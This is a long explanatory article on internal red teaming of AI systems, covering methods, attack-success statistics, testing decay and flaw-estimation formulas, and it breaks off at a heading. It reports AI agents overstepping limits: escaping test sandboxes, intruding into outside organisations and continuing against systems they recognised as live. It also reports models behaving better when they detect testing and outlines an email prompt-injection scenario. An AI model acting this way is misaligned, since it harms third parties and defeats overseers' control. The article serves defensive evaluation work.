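# Internal red teaming of AI systems: its purpose, why it weakens over time, and how to keep it rigorous during deployment

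## What internal red teaming is and what it is for

In internal red teaming, a company's staff, or tools they run, deliberately try to make one of its AI systems fail so that the company finds the flaws before they do harm. A failure is anything the company does not want the system to do, such as giving a dangerous answer, leaking a document or making an unauthorised purchase. Developers do this before they release a model, and some continue while their own employees use the model every day.

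In a small example from 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a version of Claude run a shop for staff in the lunchroom of its San Francisco office. Staff dealt with the agent, called Claudius, over the company's chat service. When they voted on a name for a second agent that would be the shop's chief executive, one employee claimed without evidence that their whole part of the organisation had voted for a particular name. Claudius accepted the claim, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) report on the experiment's second phase. It then confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that a human member of staff had won the post. The people overseeing the project had to take control back.

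Nobody lost much by this, but it revealed two fairly specific weaknesses. The agent took one person's word for what other people had decided, and it let a vote about a label change who was in charge. Anyone thinking of giving the same agent a budget or access to code would want to know about both beforehand. The first could be fixed by counting votes somewhere the agent can check, and the second by not letting the agent make appointments. If Claudius had asked for proof, the employee would have learned only that this claim, put this way, did not work that day.

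### From war games to language models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red teaming to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s, using teams that attacked classified systems to find weaknesses, and in the 1990s companies hired "tiger teams" to do much the same work. NIST, the US standards institute, has a glossary entry for *red team* whose computer-security definition keeps this meaning of a group with permission to imitate an adversary's attack in order to improve the defence.

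An older and broader sense of the term is at least as useful here. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) describes a red team as a group that an organisation sets up to challenge its own plans, programmes and assumptions. The team may play the enemy or devil's advocate. The board wanted more red teaming partly because it tempers the complacency that often follows success, which is also a good reason for a company to attack a product that seems to be working.

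Anthropic's researchers were early to apply the method to language models on a large scale. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 American crowdworkers to talk with an AI assistant and try to make it behave badly. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end rated the attack from 0 to 4. The workers produced 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes with four levels of protection. The study settled what most people in AI now mean by red teaming, which is probing a model for harmful outputs and then changing the model so that it stops producing them. It was not internal red teaming in the strict sense, because the attackers were hired crowdworkers.

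President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people about the practice for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* and found that most exercises have four basic steps: gather critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to elicit bad behaviour, and use the evidence to fix the system and test later ones.

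Majumdar and his co-authors think red teaming has lost part of its scope. They argue that typing hostile prompts into a finished model tests the model but leaves out the people, permissions and routines around it. The Claudius case partly supports this objection, because the failure there came from both the model's credulity and a voting procedure that nobody could check.

### How it differs from other ways of finding failures

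A fixed test suite stays the same from one model version to the next. It is easy to repeat and good for comparing versions, but unlike a person, it cannot change its approach after a refusal. In earlier work, Ganguli and colleagues' group had given models a prompt containing sample conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, which considerably reduced toxic output on fixed tests. Against live attackers, the same prompt made no discernible difference to how often the attackers reported success. The researchers suggest that the prompts in the fixed tests were less adversarial than the attackers' conversations. These results are from 2022 and are weak evidence of how robust current models are, but the reason for the gap does not depend on the age of the models.

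In everyday staff use, people do ordinary work with the model and notice failures by chance. This can be hard to distinguish from red teaming. For example, an Anthropic engineer asked Claudius about a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and the chief-executive agent were both ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. It is unclear from Anthropic's account whether the engineer knew about the law. If the engineer did, the question was effective red teaming; otherwise, the flaw came to light only because a colleague happened to know an obscure law and spoke up, which a company cannot rely on.

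Unlike outside testing, internal red teaming is done by the developer's own staff. Government institutes in the United States and Britain test some developers' models. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, Anthropic credits them with challenging its assumptions about what counts as evidence and reports that they work better with deeper access. Staff usually have that access already and can start months before anyone outside sees the model, but they lack independence from the people who built it.

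### What companies use it for

The most obvious purpose is to find flaws that nobody has thought of. A few well-placed insiders can find some that a crowd misses. Ganguli and colleagues collected a dataset of 38,961 attacks, but they also informally attacked their own models and found successful types of attack that were not in the dataset.

Red teaming also tests safeguards, meaning anything a company adds to prevent or catch a failure. Anthropic introduced the chief-executive agent partly to stop Claudius from handing out discounts, and discounts fell by about 80%. But the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It also welcomed the onion contract. Anyone who checked only the discounts would have missed these problems and judged the safeguard a success. Both agents ran on the same underlying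 model, so Anthropic finds it unsurprising that they shared many blind spots.

Red teaming also helps a company decide whether to let its staff use a model widely and, later, whether to release it. Californian law requires large developers to review whether their precautions are adequate at both points but sets no minimum standard for them, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, a news report of July 2026. The company therefore decides how much weight to give a red team's findings. It can also have to revisit its decision, as OpenAI did when it withdrew one model from its own staff because of how the model behaved, improved the safeguards and then redeployed it internally.

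Finally, the company can reuse a successful attack as data. Ganguli and colleagues used the workers' choices between replies to train a second model that scored replies for harmfulness, and then used those scores to make the assistant safer. A company can also turn the attack into a regression test, which checks whether a fixed flaw has come back. It should do so because an announced fix may not work, and someone has to check again to find out. In the first phase of the shop experiment, an employee asked Claudius why it offered a staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius agreed with the objection and announced that it would drop discount codes, but it was offering them again within days, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* report on that phase.

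### What a failed attack does not prove

One successful attack proves that a system has a flaw, but even a hundred failed attacks don't prove that it is safe, because they may all have missed a flaw. In the shop's first phase, employees tried to order sensitive items and to get instructions for making harmful substances, and Claudius refused. The same agent gave away a tungsten cube to people who talked it into discounts. Its refusals were worth knowing about, but Anthropic could learn nothing from them about its bookkeeping.

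Gaps in what testers try are easy to miss because they don't appear in the results. Ganguli and colleagues tested models whose training data included Python code, but none of the attacks they observed asked for malicious code. A summary of the successes and failures would have shown no problem with code because nobody had tested for one.

The share of red-team attacks that succeed is not an estimate of how often the system fails in ordinary use, because red teamers deliberately pick the worst cases. To estimate that failure rate, a company needs records of ordinary use.

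### Internal deployment

Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public ever gets access. This follows *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), which proposes defining it as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) adds that the system must be doing actual work, which excludes a model still being built.

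Internal deployment can last a long time, and some models may never be released. Pistillo (2026) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. Anthropic gave its staff several successive versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during training, and more of them began using it over time.

The AI systems a company's staff use can differ considerably from those its customers later get. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request and which companies keep for research because refusals get in the way. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that the standard practice in cybersecurity evaluations is also to run models without the cyber safeguards that ship with the released versions. Internal systems may also have permissions that no customer's chatbot has, such as reading the company's private code, writing some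 of it, starting training runs, and calling on other AI systems. An employee may be able to rewrite the system's standing instructions. Internal use is also no longer small in scale. Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80% of its code.

A red team that attacks only the version meant for customers is therefore not testing the system that has access to the code. A public product attracts complaints from users and scrutiny from researchers and journalists, but Kwon and Casper point out that internal use produces no such signals unless the company chooses to disclose them. During internal deployment, the company's own testers may be the only people trying to make the system fail.

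### Detection rate and decay

How much a quiet result is worth depends on how good the testers are at finding things. Call one bounded exercise, with a set scope, time and group of testers, a round. Its detection rate is the chance that it finds a flaw that is present. If $p$ is the probability, before the round, that the system has a certain flaw, and $d$ is the detection rate for that flaw, then after a round that finds nothing the probability is

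$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

Suppose a system has a 50% chance of having a flaw, and testers never report a flaw that isn't there. If testers detect 80% of flaws, a round that finds nothing lowers the probability to about 17%. If they detect only 20%, a round that finds nothing produces the same report but lowers the probability only to about 44%, so the company learns very little.

Decay is a fall in the detection rate over time for the same effort. Effort here means what the company supplies, such as people, hours and access. It does not include how hard the testers try, so if they try less, the detection rate can fall. Decay is easy to confuse with progress because both can reduce the number of findings. Suppose a system has 20 flaws and the first round of testing finds ten. If the next round finds five, the company may have repaired the first ten and found half of the rest. Or it may have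 repaired nothing, while its testers' detection rate fell from half to a quarter.

After many months, Anthropic noticed that its internal red teaming of Claudius, the AI agent running its lunchroom shop, had slowed down, and thought the novelty of tricking it might be wearing off. It then handed the shop to reporters at the Wall Street Journal. According to the reporter's account, as carried by To Vima, the agent gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5. This shows that new testers could still find plenty to exploit, but it doesn't measure what the staff had stopped finding, because the reporters worked in a different office, had different habits, and tested the old setup as well as the new one.

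Red teaming may not always weaken over time. The Defense Science Board singled out a US Navy programme that had looked for weaknesses in missile submarines since the early 1970s and that the board considered still effective in 2003. This assessment is the board's opinion rather than a measured detection rate.

Red teaming of AI systems in long internal use weakens for five main reasons. Testers run out of ideas and return to attacks whose outcomes they could have predicted. Staff who have worked with a model for months without a serious failure stop watching for one. A model may detect that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave better than it does in ordinary use. New versions, tools and permissions change the system, so earlier rounds describe a system that no longer exists. Finally, when managers ignore what testers report, the flaws remain and the testers lose their reason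 to look for more.

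## How an internal exercise is run

In a round of red teaming, the company first decides which harms to look for and which system to test. It then chooses testers, gives them access and lets them attack. Next it grades the results, ranks the findings and repairs the flaws, and the round ends when someone has checked that the repairs work. An early mistake is hard to spot later. If a team attacks the wrong version of a system, it can still grade its results carefully and repair everything it finds, but the version people use will be no safer.

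Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 it had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) presents eight lessons from that work. They are advice based on the team's experience, not experimental results.

### Choosing the harms and the attackers

The Microsoft team starts by asking what the system can do and where people will use it. It then picks an outcome that would do real damage and works backwards to how somebody could cause it. Testers who start from their favourite attacks are more likely to produce findings that matter to nobody. One customer might use a language model to write stories while another uses the same model to summarise patient records, and an invented detail that is harmless in a story could mislead a doctor. The model's abilities also affect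 which attacks are worth trying, since some put a request into a code that a small model can't read.

For each attack, the team records the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness and the impact. In one of its examples, the system is an assistant that summarises a user's emails. The actor is a scammer, whose method is to email the user a message containing hidden instructions to the assistant. The weakness is that language models often fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from text they are only meant to read. The impact might be that the user clicks on a malicious link and loses data. The actor can also be someone who means no harm, such as an engineer in an internal deployment who asks an agent to tidy a folder and loses files that a colleague needed.

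*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) is about outside testers, but its planning question works equally well for staff: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" Planning should produce a short list of specific questions, such as whether an email from a stranger can make the assistant send the user's files elsewhere.

An internal exercise often goes wrong when the company takes its list of harms from an existing benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Benchmarks measure harms that somebody has already defined, but Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that red teaming also has to look for new ones. As models became more persuasive, for example, their team built a prototype to test whether one could run a scam by itself, connecting a model to speech software so that it could speak with a victim. A team working from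 a list of forbidden topics would probably not have tried this.

### Settling which system to test

The company next decides whether to test the bare model or the model together with its tools, permissions and safeguards. For agents, Anthropic evaluates the model and its harness (the software that feeds it inputs and runs its tools) together. Testing the email assistant's bare model shows whether it follows hidden instructions, but the company must test the whole product to learn whether a filter removes the link or whether the assistant has permission to send files.

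Microsoft's testers have found that an attack that works on a model alone may fail against the product, and that testers who ignore the databases and filters around the model will probably miss important flaws. Language models amplify old security risks as well as creating new ones, so someone also has to check the ordinary software. Testing everything together makes the results harder to interpret. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that widening the scope from a model to a system, and then to several agents, adds sources of variation at each step.

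The stage of development matters as well. Ahmad and colleagues compare four versions that a company might give its testers:

| Version | What testers can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | What the model can do, early enough to shape later training | Does not show how safe the product will be |
| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether the model's refusals hold | Still differs from the product |
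| Before release, with safeguards on the model and the system around it | Whether filters and similar protections hold | May lack the detection and response that the live product has |
| After release | How the whole product holds up, including detection and response | Users have already had access |

When staff already work with one of the early versions, the company has to test that version as a product in use.

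This step should produce a written record of the model version, its standing instructions, tools, permissions and settings. Leaving out one setting can make the results misleading, because changing it can greatly alter how often attacks succeed. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 commercial models for its *Proprietary Problems* (2026). When the testers switched on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of attacks spread over several messages fell from 88.3% to 43.5%, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*.

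### Choosing testers: specialists or the whole staff

A company can keep a standing team of specialists, invite all its employees to take part, or do both. Microsoft's specialists look for risks and leave the fixes to the product teams. Because they do this all the time, they can build up methods and tools. For example, they wrote PyRIT, which automates parts of the work, when there were too many products to test by hand. They say automation helps them cover more risks but human judgement remains crucial.

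Salesforce tried the open approach on Agentforce for Developers, a tool that writes code for its business software. *Ethical Hacking Practices Prove Successful in Building Trusted AI Products*, by Cha, Lugo and Tan, describes an internal bug bounty in which employees reported suspected flaws and the highest-scoring report won a cash prize. Some employees explored whether the tool would favour attributes such as gender when it wrote code to predict customers' purchases. People who know the business are well placed to notice that kind of flaw.

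The employees' reports didn't cover some areas well enough, so the company's responsible-AI team then wrote its own prompts for those areas. An outside firm also tested the tool. The contest was open, but the prize went to a product vulnerability engineer, whose job is to look for flaws.

Salesforce says that new guardrails cut problematic outputs from adversarial prompts by 90%. That figure doesn't measure what the bounty achieved, because the guardrails came after extra testing by the specialists. Cha and colleagues don't give the number of prompts or the earlier failure rate, or say whether the final test used new prompts. If it reused the prompts that guided the repairs, a large drop would be unsurprising.

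Neither company reports comparing the two approaches on the same product. A bounty draws on many kinds of knowledge at little cost, but a prize for the best single report encourages people to look for one striking flaw and gives them little reason to check the dull areas. A manager can assign those areas to specialists. For a deployment that lasts months, it seems sensible to have specialists run the rounds and to hold an occasional bounty for ideas they wouldn't have had.

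Both groups need suitable access and instructions. Ahmad and colleagues note that API access lets testers send many prompts automatically, while the ordinary interface is closest to what users will experience. Open-ended instructions suit a search for unknown risks, but a check on a known risk needs a defined attacker and a standard report format. The usual mistake is to withhold something the test depends on, such as access to an agent's payment tool when testers need to find out whether the agent overspends.

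### Attacking and keeping records

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple attacks often work as well as methods that compute an attack from the model's internal mathematics, and sometimes better. The mathematical methods take a lot of computing power and usually need full access to the model, and real attackers tend to use easier ones. Against a finished product, the most effective attacks often combine several weaknesses. Testing every type of input also helps. When the team tested a model that accepts both text and images, they found that the image input was much more vulnerable. Testers who only typed their requests would have missed this.

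Testers should record every attempt in full, including the failures, because an attack's success rate can't be calculated from its successes alone. OpenAI asks its outside testers to submit their prompts, the model's replies, the type of problem, a risk rating and their reasons for that rating. Testers should also note problems they weren't looking for. During tests of GPT-4o's speech feature, testers found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice, even though they hadn't tried to make it do so.

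### Grading the results

Graders mark these records as passes or failures, and they need the rules before they see the results. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* advises researchers to state precisely what counts as each. In the email example, the company must decide whether the assistant fails if it shows the malicious link but warns the user about it. If graders decide this after seeing the results, they may be tempted to choose the answer that makes the product look better. Harmful content is especially hard to grade, and Microsoft's team describes such harms as pervasive but difficult to measure.

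Many companies now use AI models as graders because people can't read every conversation. According to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic warns that these graders may overlook harmful information, favour longer answers or prefer models from their own developer. They may also pass an answer that contains harmful information because it includes a warning. Anthropic recommends checking the graders against human experts.

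Human reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged faulty training environments at the company, but reviewers dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

### What an attack success rate means

Once the grades are in, the company can calculate an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the failure sought under stated rules for attempts and grading. The number of attempts makes an enormous difference. If each independent attempt succeeds 2% of the time, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

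$$1-(1-0.02)^n$$

This gives 2% for one attempt, about 18% for ten, 64% for 50 and 87% for 100. Two companies with equally weak systems could therefore publish rates of 2% and 64% because one allowed a single attempt per request and the other allowed 50. Readers can't compare such rates without knowing how many attempts each company allowed.

Even with the limits stated, converting one figure into the other is risky, because the formula holds only if attempts are independent. If 2% of requests always succeed and the others never do, repeating each request 50 times leaves the rate at 2%. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts.

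Small tests can also miss failures. A system that fails on 2% of attempts has about a 36% chance of getting through 50 attempts without failing. Ryan notes in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that this is one reason Anthropic tells developers to report statistical uncertainty alongside their scores.

A low failure rate can also mean many failures when a company runs a system often. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of one test. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce 1,500 escape attempts. Anthropic points out that the model could not complete the task in those tests without escaping.

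### Single prompts and whole conversations

On 13 November 2026 Anthropic published *Building strong safety evaluations*, which gives recommendations for safety testing based on the company's own experience. It acknowledges that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on tests that somebody built. Anthropic is particularly concerned about two common ways of scoring.

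One measure is the refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on this measure but fail a person in crisis who needs sympathy and directions to human help. In biology and cybersecurity, a good answer often helps with the legitimate part of a request and withholds the dangerous details. Anthropic therefore wants developers to count needless refusals as well as harmful answers. If a company counted only harmful answers, it could improve its safety score by making the model refuse requests it should answer.

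Tests that use a single prompt can mislead as well, because people often get harmful information out of a model gradually. In an example Kumari describes, a user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless, but the whole conversation shows that the user is preparing a romance scam. Anthropic has one AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers, so that the conversation can develop differently each time. The tested model fails the entire conversation if it gives even one inappropriate answer.

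That rule is strict, and as with repeated attempts, the chance of failure rises with each turn. A model that gives a bad answer 2% of the time, independently at each turn, would fail about 18% of ten-turn conversations. A company that reports a failure rate for conversations therefore has to say how long they were.

Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages about suicide or self-harm that involved clear risk, but its score in longer conversations was 86%.

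Cisco found larger differences in May 2026, using 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 prompts spread over 1,456 conversations. According to SC Media, the attack success rate rose from 2.7% with single prompts to 24.7% in conversations for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from 18.1% to 73.3% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The rate was lower in conversations for three Amazon models, including Nova Micro, where it fell from 64.9% to 30.9%.

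More turns can't fully explain the gap, since extra chances alone would not make a model safer. The kinds of attack probably mattered too. Newer models have replaced several of those Cisco tested, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. But because either rate can be the higher one, a company can't estimate one from the other and has to run both tests. Cisco suggests a manual review before deployment whenever the two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, as they did for eight of the 15 models.

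### Ranking, fixing and retesting

The team then ranks the graded findings by how urgently each needs repair. Attack success rate is not enough to set the order, because frequency is only part of the risk. An assistant that is rude in 40% of attacks may need less urgent attention than one that sends private files to a stranger in 1%. Whoever sets the order needs to know what the system can access, who could carry out the attack and whether anyone could undo the damage. Each finding also needs a named person who will deal with it.

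The team that built the product then decides how to fix the problem, and may need more than one repair. For the email assistant, developers could filter links, withdraw the permission to send files and train the model to ignore instructions inside messages. A slightly different message may still work if they block only the tester's exact wording, but defences that are too broad may stop the assistant from summarising harmless emails. When outside testers found a type of prompt that evaded the defences of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, the company strengthened them against that whole category of failure before deploying the system.

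Retesting shows whether the repair worked. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the process to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before a company decides on release. A useful retest repeats the original attack, tries variations on it and includes harmless requests to check that the system still handles them properly. The company can keep the original attack as a regression test, and it should also repeat attacks that earlier repairs stopped, because a new repair can undo an old one.

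Passing the retest still leaves much uncertain. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says in the same report that it is very difficult to learn much about a model beyond the settings people tested it in. Microsoft's eighth lesson is that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete.

### Keeping the test from doing harm

Testing a capable agent can itself be dangerous, particularly if the company switches off safeguards to see what the agent can do. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took part but an unreleased research model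 was mainly responsible. OpenAI says the agents were trying to complete their tests. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.

The news led Anthropic to review its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic ran the tests with an outside partner, Irregular, and a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI reports that its models also reached the public internet because of a misconfiguration at Irregular.

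The three Claude models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real, according to CyberScoop. Opus 4.7 identified the systems as live and continued. Mythos 5 noticed similar signs but concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest model, which is unreleased, stopped. Two of the three organisations noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them.

Anthropic found these incidents in six of 141,006 runs, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

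Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own, while it added more layers. A new monitor checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved its riskiest internal cyber tests to more strongly isolated environments.

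Anthropic now asks outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow similar rules, and says it follows them itself. Cyber tests have no internet access by default, and testers verify this before every evaluation. Before a test begins, they have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sealed environment. They also check that the task is solvable, because an agent given an impossible task may look for a workaround outside the permitted area. Ryan reports that by November, Anthropic had temporarily stopped running many tests that give models internet access.

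Anthropic now also wants testers to tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access. In the July incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, which was false and may have encouraged it to treat real systems as part of the exercise. An instruction not to use the internet still applies if someone has left a connection open.

There is some evidence that clear rules help keep agents inside a test environment. In November 2026 Anthropic published Siren, a test that gives agents routine tasks in deliberately weakened environments and leaves something useful just outside. An agent that gets out enters a second environment with no connection to the real world. Across more than 1,700 scenarios, recent Claude models looked or tried to go outside 21–32% of the time, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can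 Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). When the instructions described the environment and its rules, the figure fell to about 2% or less. Such rules make a test safer but change what it measures. A company whose staff give agents vague instructions also needs to know how the agents behave without the rules, which it can test more safely with a second sealed environment.

OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the Hugging Face intrusion, and asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on its latest models. According to Asianet Newsable, it said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

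Anthropic also retested the Mythos 5 incident by running two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, through a simulated version of it. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at what Anthropic calls "concerning rates". They took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

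## Why repeated testing finds fewer new flaws

When a monthly round of red teaming finds fewer new flaws than the last, the system may have become safer or the testing may have become weaker.

The company needs more than the monthly counts to tell the two apart. It could give the same version to new testers and see whether they find flaws that the regular testers missed. It could also have two teams test separately and compare their lists, or plant flaws and count how many the testers catch.

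### Why the count falls

Testers find the easy flaws first. Imagine a system with 20 flaws. Ten are easy, and a round has a 50% chance of finding each of them. The other ten are hard, and the chance for each is 5%. Developers repair everything the testers find, and the repairs always work. On average, four rounds would go like this:

| Round | New flaws found | Easy flaws left | Hard flaws left |
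|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 8.1 |

By the fourth round, the number of new findings has fallen by about four-fifths, but nearly nine of the 20 flaws remain. The testers are still as good at finding each kind of flaw, but their average detection rate has dropped from 27.5% in the first round to about 8% for the flaws a fifth round would face, because nearly all of those are hard to find. New findings can therefore decline without testers losing skill or interest. The remaining flaws aren't necessarily minor. For example, an agent might leak private files only when two particular tools are switched on together. Testers would rarely try that combination, but the leak could do a lot of damage.

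Second, repairs remove the flaws that familiar attacks can find and leave the rest. Boris Beizer named this the "pesticide paradox" in the second edition of his book *Software Testing Techniques*, which testRigor's *The Pesticide Paradox* dates to 1990. He wrote that every method of preventing or finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs" that the method can't deal with. *ISTQB Foundation Level*, a set of study notes for a software testing certificate, lists the paradox as a principle: the same tests, when repeated, eventually stop finding new defects, and testers may need to change them.

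The comparison with insects fits AI systems better than ordinary software, whose bugs don't breed and become resistant. Developers often train a model, or the filters around it, on the attacks that testers found, so the system changes in response to the test. If it learns to resist the general type of attack, testers find fewer flaws in later rounds because fewer remain. If it learns to recognize only those particular attacks, they stop working but slightly different ones still succeed.

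Some repairs also work against new attacks. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a test that used about 16,000 prompts from a previous red-teaming exercise. The company split the prompts into an earlier and a later half. It had a language model write variations on the attacks in the earlier half and used them to train a classifier, a separate model that blocks dangerous requests and answers. The attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the rate of needless blocking on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

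That is encouraging, but both halves came from the same exercise, and the people who wrote the later attacks faced the old safeguards. Someone facing the new classifier would see which attacks it blocked and try something else. Anthropic expects that some future attacks will get past such defences entirely and require a different kind of protection.

### Estimating what remains

A company can get some idea of what its testers have missed by making three simple estimates from records it already keeps. Each estimate depends on assumptions that can easily be false in red teaming.

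The first comes from ecology. A biologist who surveys insects in a rainforest knows that the sample has missed some species and wants to know how many. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, pointed out that software testers have the same problem, with test inputs in place of insects and kinds of program behaviour in place of species. One tool that carries over is the Good-Turing estimator. If testers make $n$ attempts, and $f_1$ is the number of flaws that turned up exactly once, the chance that the next attempt finds a new flaw is roughly

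$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

With 12 flaws seen exactly once in 400 attempts, this gives 12/400, or 3%.

Flaws seen many times don't add to the estimated chance that the next attempt will find a new one. If the 400 attempts were shuffled into a random order, the last one would count as a discovery only if its flaw appeared nowhere else in the list. That is true of 12 of the 400 attempts, so the last one has a 3% chance of being a discovery, and the next attempt should have about the same chance.

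Teams more often go by how long it has been since anyone found something, which can badly mislead them. Böhme ran a fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of altered inputs, on a library that reads image files. After 24 hours, the search was nearly finished, but the time since the fuzzer last found a new path through the code made it seem more productive than before. That time was 31 seconds, down from 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark. Over the same 12 hours, the number of paths seen exactly once had dropped from 447 to 95 while the number of inputs had doubled, and the estimated chance of a new path had fallen from about seven in a million to less than one in a million. Six more days of fuzzing raised the estimated share of paths covered by only about two percentage points.

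The method also works when testers have found no flaws. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that Good-Turing then gives an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes an error. The tester counts kinds of behaviour instead of flaws. Suppose 400 attacks on an assistant all fail, but 12 kinds of reply appear only once each. The chance that the next attack produces a new kind of reply is about 12/400, or 3%. A successful attack would produce a new kind of reply, so the chance that the next one succeeds is at most about 3%.

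All this assumes that the next attempt will resemble the earlier ones. Ten minutes into one run, Böhme's method predicted that the fuzzer's coverage would rise from 70.5% of the program's statements to 71.7% in the next five minutes. It rose to 83.3%, because the fuzzer builds on inputs that have worked and had reached a new part of the program. A human tester with a good idea can exceed a forecast in the same way. The estimate also covers only what the testing method can reach. If a team types all its attacks in English, the 3% applies only to typed English attacks, not to images or other languages.

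The way people work can also distort the count. Testers rarely repeat an attack that has already succeeded, and if developers repair a flaw right away, nobody can find it again. Both habits increase the number of flaws seen exactly once, which makes the estimate too high. The estimate therefore suits automated attempts, or a group of people who test separately before developers repair anything.

### Comparing two teams

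The second estimate, capture-recapture, gives a number of flaws instead of a chance. Biologists use it to count fish: they catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many of the next catch carry marks. A company can do this with two teams that test the same version separately. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with ten on both lists. The second team found ten of the first team's 20, which is half. If it also found half of all the flaws, its 15 imply that there are 30 in total:

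$$\frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

Together the teams have found 25 flaws, so about five remain. The calculation also gives their detection rates, 20 out of 30 for the first team and 15 out of 30 for the second.

A company can use this estimate to interpret a falling count. Suppose that six months later one team finds only six flaws and the other finds five. If four flaws are on both lists, the estimated total is between seven and eight, and the teams are finding most of them. The system has probably improved. If only one flaw is on both lists, the estimated total is 30, and each team is finding a fifth of them or less. The test has become much weaker, even though the teams' counts are the same as in the first case. With numbers this small, one more or one fewer shared flaw changes the estimate a great deal, so a company should not rely on a single comparison.

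The estimate will usually be too low, because testers tend to think alike. Suppose a system has 20 easy flaws, each of which a team has a 70% chance of finding, and 30 hard ones with a 10% chance. Two teams would each find about 17 flaws, with about ten on both lists. The formula would then give a total of about 29 instead of the actual 50. The lists overlap so much because both teams find the easy flaws, but under the formula a large overlap implies that few flaws remain to be found. The estimate will be even further off if the teams share training and tools and talk to each other regularly.

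The estimate can also be far too high. If a manager tells one team to attack the email assistant and the other to attack the coding agent, their lists will hardly overlap, which inflates the estimate. The teams need the same scope, and someone has to decide which findings count as the same flaw before comparing the lists.

### When nothing has gone wrong

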